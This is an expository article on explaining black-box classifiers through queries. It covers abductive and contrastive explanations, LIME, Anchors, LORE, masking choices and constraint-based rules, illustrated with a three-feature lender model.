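# Explaining black-box classifiers by querying them: symbolic rules, causal explanations and how they compare with feature attribution

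## What it means to explain a classifier by querying it

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify an email as spam or not spam, or a loan application as approved or refused. The input consists of features, each with its own range of possible values. An explanation is an answer to the question of why the classifier assigned a particular input, called the instance, to its class.

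Some methods explain a classifier by examining its internals, such as the branches of a decision tree or the weights of a neural network. Others treat the classifier as a black box and use only the outputs it returns for the inputs they submit. A query is one input together with its output. From a collection of queries, these methods derive a logical rule ("any applicant with these two properties gets a loan") or a causal claim ("without this property, the applicant would not have got the loan").

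### A lender's model

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no features of an applicant: sufficient income ($x_1$), collateral ($x_2$) and a guarantor ($x_3$), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It approves anyone who has sufficient income and at least one of the other two, so it computes $\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$. An outsider sees only the model's decisions, one for each of the eight possible combinations of feature values.

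| Income | Collateral | Guarantor | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

The instance is (1,1,1), an applicant who has everything and gets the loan.

### Why, and why not otherwise

An abductive explanation answers the question "why approved?" with a set of features whose values are enough for the decision. Write $\mathbf{v}$ for the instance. A set $X$ of features is enough if every input that agrees with the instance on $X$ gets the same class, whatever its other features are:

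$$\forall \mathbf{x}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = \kappa(\mathbf{v})$$

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, calls any such set a weak abductive explanation. It is an abductive explanation if no smaller set inside it would also be enough. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out that without this second condition, the set of all features would always qualify, since fixing the whole input trivially fixes the answer.

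For the lender, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is an abductive explanation. The lender approves both inputs that have income and collateral at 1. Income alone is not enough because the lender rejects (1,0,0), and collateral alone is not enough because it rejects (0,1,0). By the same reasoning, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ is the only other abductive explanation. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" as other names for an abductive explanation, and some authors say "certificate".

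A contrastive explanation answers "why not refused?". It is a set $Y$ of features such that changing them, and leaving everything else as it is, can produce a different class:

$$\exists \mathbf{x}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq \kappa(\mathbf{v})$$

Again, no smaller subset may meet the condition. The lender example has two contrastive explanations, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, because the approval is lost if the income is removed or if both the collateral and the guarantor are removed. The formula requires only that some change to these features alters the class. If income were a sum of money, many changes to it would not affect the approval, and the contrastive explanation would not give the amount at which the approval is lost.

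"Smallest" in both definitions means smallest by inclusion, so no proper subset also qualifies. A set of one feature and a set of two can therefore both be contrastive explanations of the same decision. Finding the set with the fewest features is a separate and usually much harder problem.

The two kinds of explanation determine each other. To overturn the approval, one has to remove at least one feature from every sufficient set. Removing income is enough, because it belongs to both $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$. Collateral belongs only to the first, so removing it works only if the guarantor is removed too. In general, the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every abductive explanation, and vice versa. A complete list of one kind therefore yields the other without further queries. Marques-Silva traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's work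 on fault diagnosis in the 1980s.

These definitions also let us state exactly when a feature matters. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation and necessary if it occurs in all of them. All three of the lender's features are relevant to this decision, and income is also necessary. If the application form recorded the applicant's star sign but the model ignored it, star sign would be irrelevant.

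Neither kind of explanation ranks the features or measures their influence. A causal explanation would add the effect of changing a feature. Setting income to 0 overturns the approval by itself, while setting collateral to 0 does so only if the guarantor is also set to 0, so collateral has a lower degree of responsibility than income. A feature attribution method such as SHAP would give each of the three features a score, with the largest for income.

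### With the model in hand, or without it

The formula for an abductive explanation ranges over every possible input. Methods handle this in two ways, which *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls model-aware and model-agnostic. A model-aware method translates the model into logic and uses a solver to prove that no counterexample exists. A model-agnostic method has only a sample of inputs and the outputs the model gave for them.

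*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) showed how the model-aware route works. The procedure starts with all the features of the instance fixed and tries releasing them one at a time. Each time, the solver checks whether the features that are still fixed force the prediction. If they do, the released feature stays free; if not, it is fixed again. This takes one solver call per feature. Applied to the lender in the order income, collateral, guarantor, the procedure keeps income, releases collateral and keeps guarantor, which gives $\{x_1, x_3\}$. In the reverse order it gives $\{x_1, x_2\}$. The order therefore determines which of several correct explanations a person sees. When Ignatiev and colleagues ran the procedure on images of handwritten digits from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanations consisted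 mostly of pixels from the bottom of the picture. They concede that this is logically correct but may give a user no reasonable hint of why the image got its label.

The solver provides a proof, which ordinary queries cannot do on a large input space, but computing it is slow even for small networks. The neural networks tested had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. For networks that told two digits apart, one explanation took about 53 seconds on average and kept about 64% of the image's 784 pixels, and no search for an explanation with the fewest pixels finished within an hour. These timings come from a 2018 laptop, so they should not carry much weight, but hardware is only part of the difficulty. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that provable explanations of neural networks rely on verification problems that are NP-complete, so every known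 algorithm can need exponential time in the worst case. Marques-Silva, who helped to start this line of work, sees no improvement since 2019 in computing such explanations for neural networks when the explanations must hold over the whole input space.

Progress has come from accepting weaker guarantees. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes explanations that hold only within a small distance of the instance. On a network that classifies traffic signs, it took 7.4 seconds per explanation, against 185 seconds for the best earlier tool, and kept slightly fewer features (322 against 338). The paper also reports the first formal explanations for a small residual network, a deeper design, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In the traffic-sign tests, though, no pixel could change by more than 0.01, so the guarantee covers only inputs that look almost identical to the instance,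 not every picture that shares the pixels kept in the explanation.

For decision trees and several other families of models, a method that uses the model's internal structure can find one explanation in polynomial time. Solvers can also handle fairly complex ensembles of trees, so someone who has such a model on their own machine has little reason to treat it as a black box.

Often, however, nobody outside has the model. A company that sells credit scores may offer an interface that accepts applications and returns decisions, and keep the rest to itself. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, count the need for access among the drawbacks of logic-based methods and add that a model's details may reveal sensitive information. An applicant, a journalist or an outside auditor is then left with queries. (The vocabulary has shifted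 here. Ignatiev and colleagues called their own method model-agnostic, by which they meant that it works for any model one can write down as constraints. In the later usage it is a model-aware method.)

### Choose, record, fit, check

*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) describes the task of explaining a black box as finding a small set of features that jointly determine the model's answer. Methods differ considerably, but most choose some inputs, record the model's answers, fit an explanation to the record and check it.

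Suppose an auditor submits four applications to the lender, which approves (1,1,1) and (1,1,0) and refuses (0,1,1) and (0,0,1). Every applicant with an income in this record got the loan, so $\{x_1\}$ looks like an abductive explanation. It is a correct sample-based explanation, because it holds over the recorded queries, but it is wrong about the model, which refuses the applicant (1,0,0) despite their income. Once the auditor adds this fifth query to the record, the smallest sets that pass are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$, which are the true explanations. Querying another applicant without an income would not have exposed the mistake.

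The fitting step includes an implicit choice of what form the explanation may take. If the auditor allowed only rules with a single condition, no rule for approval could be right, however many queries the auditor made. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) makes this choice explicit. Its worked example first determines which features matter for each recorded answer, then groups the answers by those features and encloses them in boxes, where a box is a range of values for each relevant feature. A new observation that falls into no suitable box counts as a failure and triggers a revision of the boxes.

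A single counterexample refutes a rule, but answers that agree with the rule only make it more credible unless they cover every possible input. Eight queries are enough to do that for the lender's classifier, while a classifier with thirty yes/no features would need more than a billion.

### The model and the world, one decision and all of them

Everything so far concerns the lender's model. Querying it cannot show whether applicants with a guarantor actually repay their loans. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool that extracts explanations from decision trees, has to distinguish between the model and the world because its tree can be either the model under study or a stand-in for a black box. In the first case, a rule's confidence is the estimated probability that the rule agrees with the true label. In the second, it estimates fidelity, the rate at which the rule agrees with the black box. A rule can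 have perfect fidelity to a model that is wrong about half its applicants. An auditor needs explanations that reproduce the model's errors, because an explanation that corrected them would hide them.

Causal claims are open to the same confusion. Changing the income field on a form from 0 to 1 intervenes on the model's input. Giving a real applicant a better-paid job might also bring them collateral or a guarantor, and the effect of the job on the loan is a different quantity from the effect of changing the field.

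An explanation may also cover one decision or the whole model. Fitting a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate a complex one everywhere is an attempt to explain the whole model. Abductive explanations fall between the two. They start from one instance, but $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is a true rule about every applicant with an income and collateral, including those the auditor has never seen. Marques-Silva therefore calls such explanations "localized" rather than the usual "local". A rule fitted to queries from the neighbourhood of one instance does not apply this widely. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Rule-Based Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a rule of the form "if $x_2$ is below 10" that is valid around the instance but false of the model as a whole. Even a true rule can cover only a small part of the model's behaviour. $\{x_1, x_2\}$ leaves out every refusal and the applicant who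 got the loan with a guarantor and no collateral. A complete account of the lender needs both approval rules and the statement that nobody else gets approval.

### Queries as questions about a known model

Some work on explanation uses "query" in the database sense of a question written in a formal language. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents a language in which users specify the kind of explanation they want, and a general procedure that checks whether a candidate meets that specification. The language works with partial inputs. For example, (1,1,⊥) is an application with an income and collateral, and with the guarantor left open. A built-in test checks whether every completion of it leads to approval. For the lender, every completion does, so (1,1,⊥) is sufficient.

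An earlier language, FOIL, had only two basic notions, which were whether the model accepts a complete input and whether one partial input extends another. Arenas and colleagues prove that FOIL cannot express "the abductive explanation with the fewest features", even for decision trees, and that some of its formulas are too hard to evaluate with a reasonable number of solver calls. ExplAIner adds a way to compare partial inputs by how many features they fix, and restricts how formulas can be combined. A fixed question then takes a fixed number of solver calls, provided the built-in tests are quick for the kind of model being explained, as they are for decision trees and some classes of circuit.

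FOIL can be described as treating the model as a black box, since its formulas never mention a weight or a branch. In practice, though, evaluating a formula requires a full representation of the model, because the formula's variables range over all partial inputs, of which there are 27 for the lender and $3^n$ for $n$ binary features. The notation for contrastive explanations also differs between the two literatures. ExplAIner records the part of the input that stays fixed, so the lender's $\{x_1\}$ appears there as (⊥,1,1).

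## How the queries are chosen

When a model has too many possible inputs to try them all, someone querying it has to choose which ones to submit. Four common methods are to randomly change the instance being explained, search for inputs on both sides of the decision boundary, mask parts of an image, and use the rows of an existing dataset. The choice matters because a rule that holds for one set of inputs can fail for another.

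### Random changes around the instance

LIME, a widely used method, explains a decision by fitting a small linear model to the black box's outputs near the instance. According to *Green LIME* (2025), LIME draws numerical inputs from a normal distribution centred on the instance and takes the spread of each feature from the training data. All features can change at once. Anchors, a rule-based successor to LIME, keeps the features in a candidate rule at the instance's values and varies only the rest.

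A rule can look reliable or unreliable depending on how the other features vary. The lender from the previous section requires sufficient income and either collateral or a guarantor. Suppose an auditor tests the rule "anyone with sufficient income gets the loan". The rule's precision is the share of applicants with sufficient income who get the loan. If a sampled applicant has collateral with probability $p$ and, independently, a guarantor with probability $q$, the precision is $1-(1-p)(1-q)$.

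| Source of the queries | $p$ | $q$ | Precision of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start from (1,1,1) and flip each feature with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 99% |
| Set each feature by a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Draw from a population in which few people have either | 0.1 | 0.1 | 19% |

The lender's model is the same in all three rows. An auditor who requires at least 95% precision would accept this rule after the first test but reject it after the other two. The abductive explanation, income and collateral, has 100% precision in every row because it has no counterexamples.

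Random queries also make explanations unstable. *Green LIME* notes that LIME gives different results for the same instance between runs unless the user fixes the random seed. *ABLE* (2025) attributes the instability to the many random points that miss critical parts of the decision boundary, the border between inputs of different classes. Its method queries the classifier to find pairs of similar inputs on opposite sides of that border, and it ranked best on stability in 12 of 18 comparisons. Other LIME variants, listed in the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), fit a generative model to real data and sample queries from it. These queries resemble real inputs more closely, but an outsider may not have the data.

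### A search on both sides of the boundary

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, use a genetic algorithm to find inputs near the boundary. Their method, LORE, later fits a decision tree to the answers. The search starts with copies of the instance $\mathbf{v}$. In each round it keeps the fittest inputs, swaps feature values between some of them, and replaces some values with random draws. These draws follow the frequency of each value in a set of real records. To find neighbours with a different class, the search maximises

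$$\text{fitness}_{\neq}(\mathbf{x}) = I[\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq \kappa(\mathbf{v})] + \big(1 - d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{v})\big) - I[\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{v}]$$

where $I[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. A second run, with = in place of ≠ in the first term, finds neighbours with the same class. Each run supplies half of the 1,000 neighbours. With ten rounds per run, the search can use about 10,000 queries to arrive at them.

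In the lender example, with $d$ as the share of features that differ, the formula gives the refused applicant (0,1,1) a fitness of 1.67 and the refused applicant (1,0,0) a fitness of 1.33. The search therefore favours (0,1,1), although (1,0,0) is the only input that refutes the rule "anyone with sufficient income gets the loan". Random draws would probably include (1,0,0) anyway when there are only three features, but with fifty, a preference for close neighbours could easily leave out the counterexample. Balancing the two classes also means that half of the neighbours get the opposite decision, so a rule's precision among them is not the same as its precision among real applicants.

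Guidotti and colleagues compared this genetic search with simpler ways of building a neighbourhood. The trees' agreement with the black box, measured by F1 score (1 is perfect), was 0.993 with the genetic search, 0.904 when they added random inputs to the nearest real records, and 0.855 with the 100 nearest records alone. They scored each tree on the neighbourhood that had produced it, so these figures come from different sets of inputs. The trees did less well on new inputs. When they changed an input so that the tree predicted the opposite decision, the black box's decision also changed in 59% of cases with the genetic search and 49% with the random inputs.

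They also explained the same instances ten times with LORE and with Anchors. For one type of model on German credit data, the overlap between the features in the ten rules averaged 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors, where 1 means the same features every time. The two methods build their rules differently, so the queries may not account for the whole gap. But even LORE's rules varied when the model and the instance stayed the same.

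### Masking parts of an image

Image methods usually hide some pixels and leave the others unchanged. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a tool for causal explanations that always replaces hidden pixels with a preset masking value. ReX divides the image at random into four blocks, queries the model with different combinations of blocks hidden, and then subdivides the blocks that matter.

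In the example of the lender's application form, the choice of masking value changes the explanation. The instance is (1,1,1). With 0 as the masking value, leaving only the income visible gives (1,0,0), which the lender refuses, and leaving income and collateral visible gives (1,1,0), which it approves. The smallest sets that preserve the approval are the two true abductive explanations. If the masking value is 1 instead, masking changes nothing, so even the empty set preserves the approval.

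The value 0 works because the lender's model is monotone, meaning that raising a feature from 0 to 1 never turns an approval into a refusal. If the model approves an applicant with every hidden feature set to 0, it approves them whatever those features are. Image classifiers are not monotone in this way. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a small set of pixels that a network labelled "ladybug" with the rest of the photograph masked. Restoring a few more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

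A set of pixels that passes the test with one masking value may fail with another. Kelly and Chockler define a stricter explanation that must hold under several kinds of masking, which can include laying the pixels over a different photograph. They prove that an explanation that holds under every possible masking is an abductive explanation. In their experiments, though, they set every masked pixel to 0.

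Different fillings also remove different information. *Hide and Seek* (2026) compares several: black erases both the colour and the structure of a region, a strong blur removes the detail but leaves the average colour mostly intact, and a hue shift changes only the colour. A classifier that recognised fire engines by their redness might give the same answer under the blur but a different one under black. For some images the usual filling makes little sense. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which deals with satellite and aerial images, points out that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image.

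### Inputs that never occur

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives the example of a classifier with one feature for gender and another for pregnancy. Changing the two independently produces pregnant men. LORE's random draws can produce them too, because they take each feature from its own distribution. A model trained on real records has not been trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may have little to do with its outputs for real people. If it rejected pregnant men, those rejections could lower a rule's measured precision without affecting any applicant.

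Chockler and colleagues defend masking pixels independently. They argue that covering one part of a picture does not change any other pixel, and that a photograph with an object in front of its subject is still a valid photograph. This is a good answer to the objection that pixels influence one another, but it does not show that a network treats a heavily masked picture normally. For ResNet50, a standard image network, ReX's explanations kept about 3% to 4% of the picture on average, so the query that confirmed each explanation hid nearly all of it.

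Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show what can go wrong. Their network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. After they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, it answered "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The name for this distortion is missingness bias. To measure it, one masks features at random and compares the share $P'(c)$ of masked inputs that the model puts in class $c$ with the share $P(c)$ for the original inputs:

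$$\text{bias} = \sum_c P'(c)\,\log\frac{P'(c)}{P(c)}$$

The result is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged. A model that found tumours in half the original scans and a tenth of the masked ones would have a bias of about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). The measure misses errors that cancel out. If masking turned as many "healthy" answers into "tumour" as "tumour" answers into "healthy", the bias would still be zero.

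As a remedy, Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a correction to its output scores, fitted so that the corrected answer for a masked input matches the model's answer for the original input. On the brain scans, this improved the explanations from LIME and SHAP by the paper's own measure. The correction is less useful to an outside auditor, because an interface that returns only "approve" or "refuse" does not supply the scores, and because the explanation describes the corrected model rather than the one that makes the decisions.

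LIME and SHAP both query a model with inputs that need not resemble real data, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes. A model that can detect such inputs could respond to them differently than to ordinary ones.

### How much the masking value changes

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how the masking value affects comparisons between feature attribution methods. They used Deletion, a common measure that masks an image's pixels one after another, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how fast the network's score for the class falls. A faster fall counts in favour of the explanation. They applied Deletion to more than 15 methods and over 2,000 photographs, with masking values that included zero, the mean, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the masking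 value.

The same thing happens in a model that adds up weighted features $w_i x_i$. Setting feature $i$ to zero removes $w_i x_i$ from the output. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the value of $x_i$. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1 and the feature values are 1 and 6. Zeroing makes the second feature look twice as important as the first (6 against 3), while noise makes the first look three times as important as the second (1.5 against 0.5). Picard and colleagues prove that, for such linear models, the attribution methods with the best Deletion score under zeroing are not the ones with the best score under noise. The example above shows that an individual explanation can change too, but their experiment ranks methods and so does not measure how often this happens.

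In tests, none of the existing masking values both removed the information in a region and kept the image similar to the network's training images. With most of them, the network assigned a class with high confidence even to a fully masked image.

A popular alternative is inpainting, where a second model fills the gap with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that this keeps the pictures realistic, which masks and blurs tend not to do. However, the second model may put back what the mask was supposed to remove. In an example from *Inpainting Insights* (2026), the mask left traces of some rose hips along its border, and the inpainting model used these traces to paint the rose hips again. A wider mask can hide the traces. Picard and colleagues also tried inpainting and found that it did not resolve the conflict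 between removing information and staying realistic.

### Real rows and known constraints

An auditor can avoid invented inputs by querying the model with the rows of an existing dataset. The auditor doesn't fix or vary any values, so their combinations and frequencies are those of the data. These rows still have to go through the model, because the outcomes recorded in the dataset may differ from the model's outputs.

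This approach can miss counterexamples that aren't in the dataset. Cooper and Amgoud observe that checking an explanation only against a dataset amounts to assuming that every other input is impossible. Income alone passed as a sufficient reason in the auditor's first four queries to the lender because none of them was (1,0,0). Explanations of different rows can also contradict each other. For example, if a classifier separates mammals from other animals, the explanation for a mouse might be that it milks its young, and the explanation for an eagle that it lays eggs. Both can hold throughout a dataset that has no platypus, but they imply opposite classes for a platypus, which does both.

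As a compromise, the auditor can test whether a set of features is sufficient by considering every input that satisfies known constraints, such as that men cannot be pregnant, and ignoring the rest. This leaves fewer inputs to check, so an explanation may need fewer features but never more. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that is sufficient under the constraints. For example, if every applicant with an income also has collateral or a guarantor, the auditor ignores (1,0,0), and income alone replaces both of the lender's two-feature explanations.

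Constraints can also create explanations out of features that the model ignores. If a model uses only gender and the instance is a pregnant woman, pregnancy is sufficient for the prediction, because every pregnant person in the constrained set is a woman. Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous and show that there can be very many of them. In one construction, the model uses only the last feature, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least about half of the others are 1 or more. With 21 features, the threshold is 10 of the other 20. If every feature of the instance is 1, any 10 of those 20 form an explanation. This gives 184,756 explanations of ten features each, in addition to the obvious one, which is the last feature alone.

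They solve this by discarding an explanation if another one applies to all the same possible inputs and to others. The explanation based on gender applies to all women and the one based on pregnancy only to some, so gender remains. In the construction with 21 features, only the last feature remains.

This filter makes the computation harder. For a known model, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is co-NP-complete, and a solver can do it by searching for one counterexample. Checking that no other explanation applies more widely is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, which most theorists believe is harder, because every possible rival explanation needs its own counterexample. Finding one explanation that passes the filter takes at most one such check per feature. With a dataset of $m$ rows and $n$ features, the computation takes far less time, though the filter still raises the time bound for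 one explanation from the order of $mn^2$ to $m^2n^2$. These are worst-case results, and Cooper and Amgoud give no running times or explanation lengths for real data.

Someone also has to supply the constraints. Kelly and Chockler, commenting on a variant of LIME that accepts them from the user, call this a hard problem that requires some knowledge of how the model works. A mistaken constraint can make an explanation false. If someone does apply with an income but no collateral or guarantor, the lender will refuse them, even though the constrained explanation gave income as sufficient for approval.

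## Fitting a rule to the answers around one decision

After choosing the queries, an auditor turns the answers into a rule. Anchors builds the rule one condition at a time, sending the model more queries along the way. LORE trains a decision tree on the answers and extracts the rule from it. Koriche and colleagues give the recorded answers to a constraint solver, which searches for the short rule with the fewest errors.

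### Anchors: one condition at a time

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule $A$ whose conditions the instance $\mathbf{v}$ meets and which almost always goes with the same class. They judge a rule by its precision and its coverage under a distribution $D$ of queries:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{\mathbf{x}\sim D}\big[\kappa(\mathbf{x})=\kappa(\mathbf{v}) \mid A(\mathbf{x})=1\big] \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{\mathbf{x}\sim D}\big[A(\mathbf{x})=1\big]$$

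An anchor is a rule whose precision reaches a threshold $\tau$. If several rules qualify, the method prefers the one with the greatest coverage. Nobody can compute the precision exactly without trying every input, so the requirement is statistical:

$$\Pr\big[\text{prec}(A) \geq \tau\big] \geq 1-\delta$$

Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which means a precision of at least 95% with at least 95% confidence.

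The search starts with a rule that has no conditions, so it applies to every input. It forms candidates by adding one of the instance's feature values to the rule as a condition, keeps the most precise candidate, and repeats until a candidate passes. Numerical features must first be divided into ranges. The search always ends because a rule that fixes every feature at the instance's value is a valid, though useless, anchor.

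Some candidate rules are clearly bad after a few queries, so Anchors uses a bandit algorithm to choose which candidates to query further. A candidate's precision is the share of its queries for which the model gives the same answer as for the instance, and the algorithm keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on it. In every round, it picks the candidate with the highest estimated precision and, from the rest, the one with the highest upper bound, and makes one query for each. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is at most 0.1 above the first's lower bound. With 95% confidence, the first candidate's precision is then within 0.1 of the best candidate's. If the precision threshold still lies between the first candidate's bounds, Anchors makes more queries until the rule clearly passes or fails.

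Suppose Anchors explains the lender's approval of (1,1,1), and a coin toss sets every feature that the rule does not fix.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conditions | 37.5% | 100% |
| Collateral | 50% | 50% |
| Guarantor | 50% | 50% |
| Income | 75% | 50% |
| Income and collateral | 100% | 25% |
| Income and guarantor | 100% | 25% |

Income has the highest precision in the first round but falls short of 95%, so the search adds a second condition. Both two-condition rules pass, and they are the lender's two abductive explanations. Their coverage is equal, so which one the user sees is random. If 60% of the sampled applicants had collateral and 20% had a guarantor, the rule with collateral would have three times the coverage, and Anchors would return that one.

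A rule needs at least 59 matching answers in a row to pass, because a rule with a precision just under 95% would match 58 answers in a row more than 5% of the time. Only two different applicants have both income and collateral, so nearly all of these queries are repeats. If the queries had stayed close to the instance, as in the first row of the previous section's table, income alone would have passed.

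Keeping only the best candidate in each round can produce a rule with unnecessary conditions. Imagine another lender that approves anyone with income and collateral, and also anyone with a guarantor and savings. Of the sampled applicants, 60% have savings and half have each of the other three. The instance has everything except savings. The most precise first condition is the guarantor (70%, against 65% for income or collateral), so the search starts there and must then add both income and collateral. Those two would have been sufficient together, and the rule without the guarantor would have covered twice as many applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore keep the ten best candidates in each round, a technique called beam search. Here it would keep income as a candidate and find the shorter rule.

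In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests on data about income, reoffending and loans, the anchors' average precision on unseen real cases was between 93% and 100%, depending on the dataset and the model. Coverage ranged from 1% to 29%. Predictions near the decision boundary need especially narrow rules. When the model gave one man a 57% probability of a high income, for example, the anchor had nine conditions. They concede that such a rule shows little more than that the case is close to the boundary.

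### LORE: reading a rule from a tree

LORE gets a fixed set of queries from the genetic search described earlier. Guidotti and colleagues train a decision tree to reproduce the black box's answers to these queries. The instance follows one path through the tree, and the conditions on that path form the rule.

In the LORE paper's example, the applicant is 22, works as a clerk and has an income of 800. The applicant's path gives the rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, then refuse". To find the counterfactual rules, LORE looks at all paths that end in the opposite decision and counts how many conditions the applicant fails on each.

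| Path to an approval | Conditions the applicant fails |
| --- | --- |
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Age above 17 and at most 25, other job | 1 |
| Age above 25, other job, income at most 1,500 | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE keeps only the paths on which the applicant fails the fewest conditions. The applicant learns that an income above 900 or a different job would have changed the decision. These rules include the values at which the decision changes, whereas a contrastive explanation only names the features to change.

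But keeping only the paths with the fewest failed conditions discards some valid counterfactuals. A tree for the original lender might split on income, then collateral, then guarantor. The applicant (1,1,1) fails one condition on the path "no income" and two on the path "income, no collateral, no guarantor". LORE would report only the first path, although losing both the collateral and the guarantor also overturns the approval.

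Both kinds of rule describe the tree, which may differ from the black box. In the 2018 tests, the tree and the black box gave the instance the same class 96% of the time, so about one rule in 25 explained a decision the black box had not made. The rules were short, averaging about two conditions on German credit data. The counterfactual rules were less reliable, with the 59% success rate mentioned earlier.

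A path can also contain conditions that the tree does not need. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) used a solver to look for conditions that could be deleted from a path without changing any prediction, because other paths already give the same class to the inputs that the shortened path would add. All 175 scikit-learn classification trees that they finished analysing had such conditions, which made up a third of the total on average. Trees from a method that optimises the whole tree at once had fewer, about 10% in the trees that had any. The exact shares may not carry over to LORE's trees, because Siala and colleagues used ordinary datasets and different software. But unneeded conditions can arise in any tree, because a path lists every split that the instance passed, including splits that matter only for other inputs.

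### Finding the best short rule

Anchors and most decision trees are built one choice at a time, so neither is guaranteed to find the best rule of a given length. Koriche and colleagues search for the best rule that uses at most $k$ features. They treat this as agnostic learning, which looks for the best-fitting rule without assuming that any rule fits perfectly.

Their rule $r$ also makes a prediction where its conditions fail. It gives the instance's class to every input that meets the conditions, and the other class to every input that does not. The aim is a low probability of error over all inputs, called the loss:

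$$L(r) = \Pr_{\mathbf{x}\sim D}\big[r(\mathbf{x}) \neq \kappa(\mathbf{x})\big]$$

The constraint program has a yes/no variable for each feature, recording whether the feature is in the rule, and one for each query, recording whether the rule disagrees with the classifier's answer. The solver minimises the number of disagreements while using at most $k$ features. If it finishes, no rule with at most $k$ features has fewer disagreements on these queries.

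A low loss does not always mean high precision. Over the lender's eight applicants, the rule "income" makes one error by approving (1,0,0), and the rule "income and collateral" makes one by refusing (1,0,1). The solver could return either rule, although the first has a precision of 75% and the second 100%. A faster variant counts only the errors among inputs that meet the rule's conditions, so it would choose the second. In the experiments, however, this variant had lower precision than the full version on 23 of 25 datasets, probably because a rule can avoid all recorded errors by applying to very few of the recorded queries.

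For $d$ yes/no features, Koriche and colleagues show that it is enough to make

$$m \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left[k \ln d + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right]$$

queries. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the solver's rule then has a loss at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest that any rule of that size can achieve. For five conditions out of 60 features, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that comes to about 4,800 queries. With 1,000 queries, the number in their main experiments, the margin is 0.22.

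From this they derive a bound on precision. Averaged over instances, the share of wrong answers among the inputs a rule covers should be no greater than the loss. They note that this need not hold for each instance. Suppose a model approves 1% of applicants in a pattern that no ten features reveal. If coin tosses set the features, a rule with ten conditions covers about one applicant in a thousand. The model refuses 99% of the applicants this rule covers, but as an explanation of an approval the rule has a loss of only 1.1%, because it correctly predicts a refusal for nearly everyone else.

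This example also casts doubt on the average. The proof assumes one fixed rule for all instances, but the method fits a new rule to each. Rules for the 1% of instances that are approvals are wrong 99% of the time, and rules for the refusals are wrong 1% of the time. The average error is therefore about 2%, twice the loss.

In the experiments, the rules explained the decisions of neural networks on 25 tabular datasets. Rules with five features were wrong for less than 20% of the inputs they covered on 20 of the datasets, and for less than 10% on nine. On two medical datasets, they were wrong for more than half, which suggests that no short rule fits those models. On most datasets, the solver reached its 60-second limit and returned the best rule it had found, without proving it was the best possible.

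Anchors took less than a second but did worse on every dataset, with errors between 28% and 97%. The comparison is not a fair test of the two searches. Koriche and colleagues attribute some of the worst results to rules that predicted a different class from the black box, which the original definition of an anchor does not allow. They also tested all rules on random strings of yes/no features, each standing for a range of an attribute, so a string could put one person in two age brackets at once. The published version of Anchors instead estimates precision on tabular data by combining the rule's conditions with values from real rows.

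### Conflicts, cost and length in recent tests

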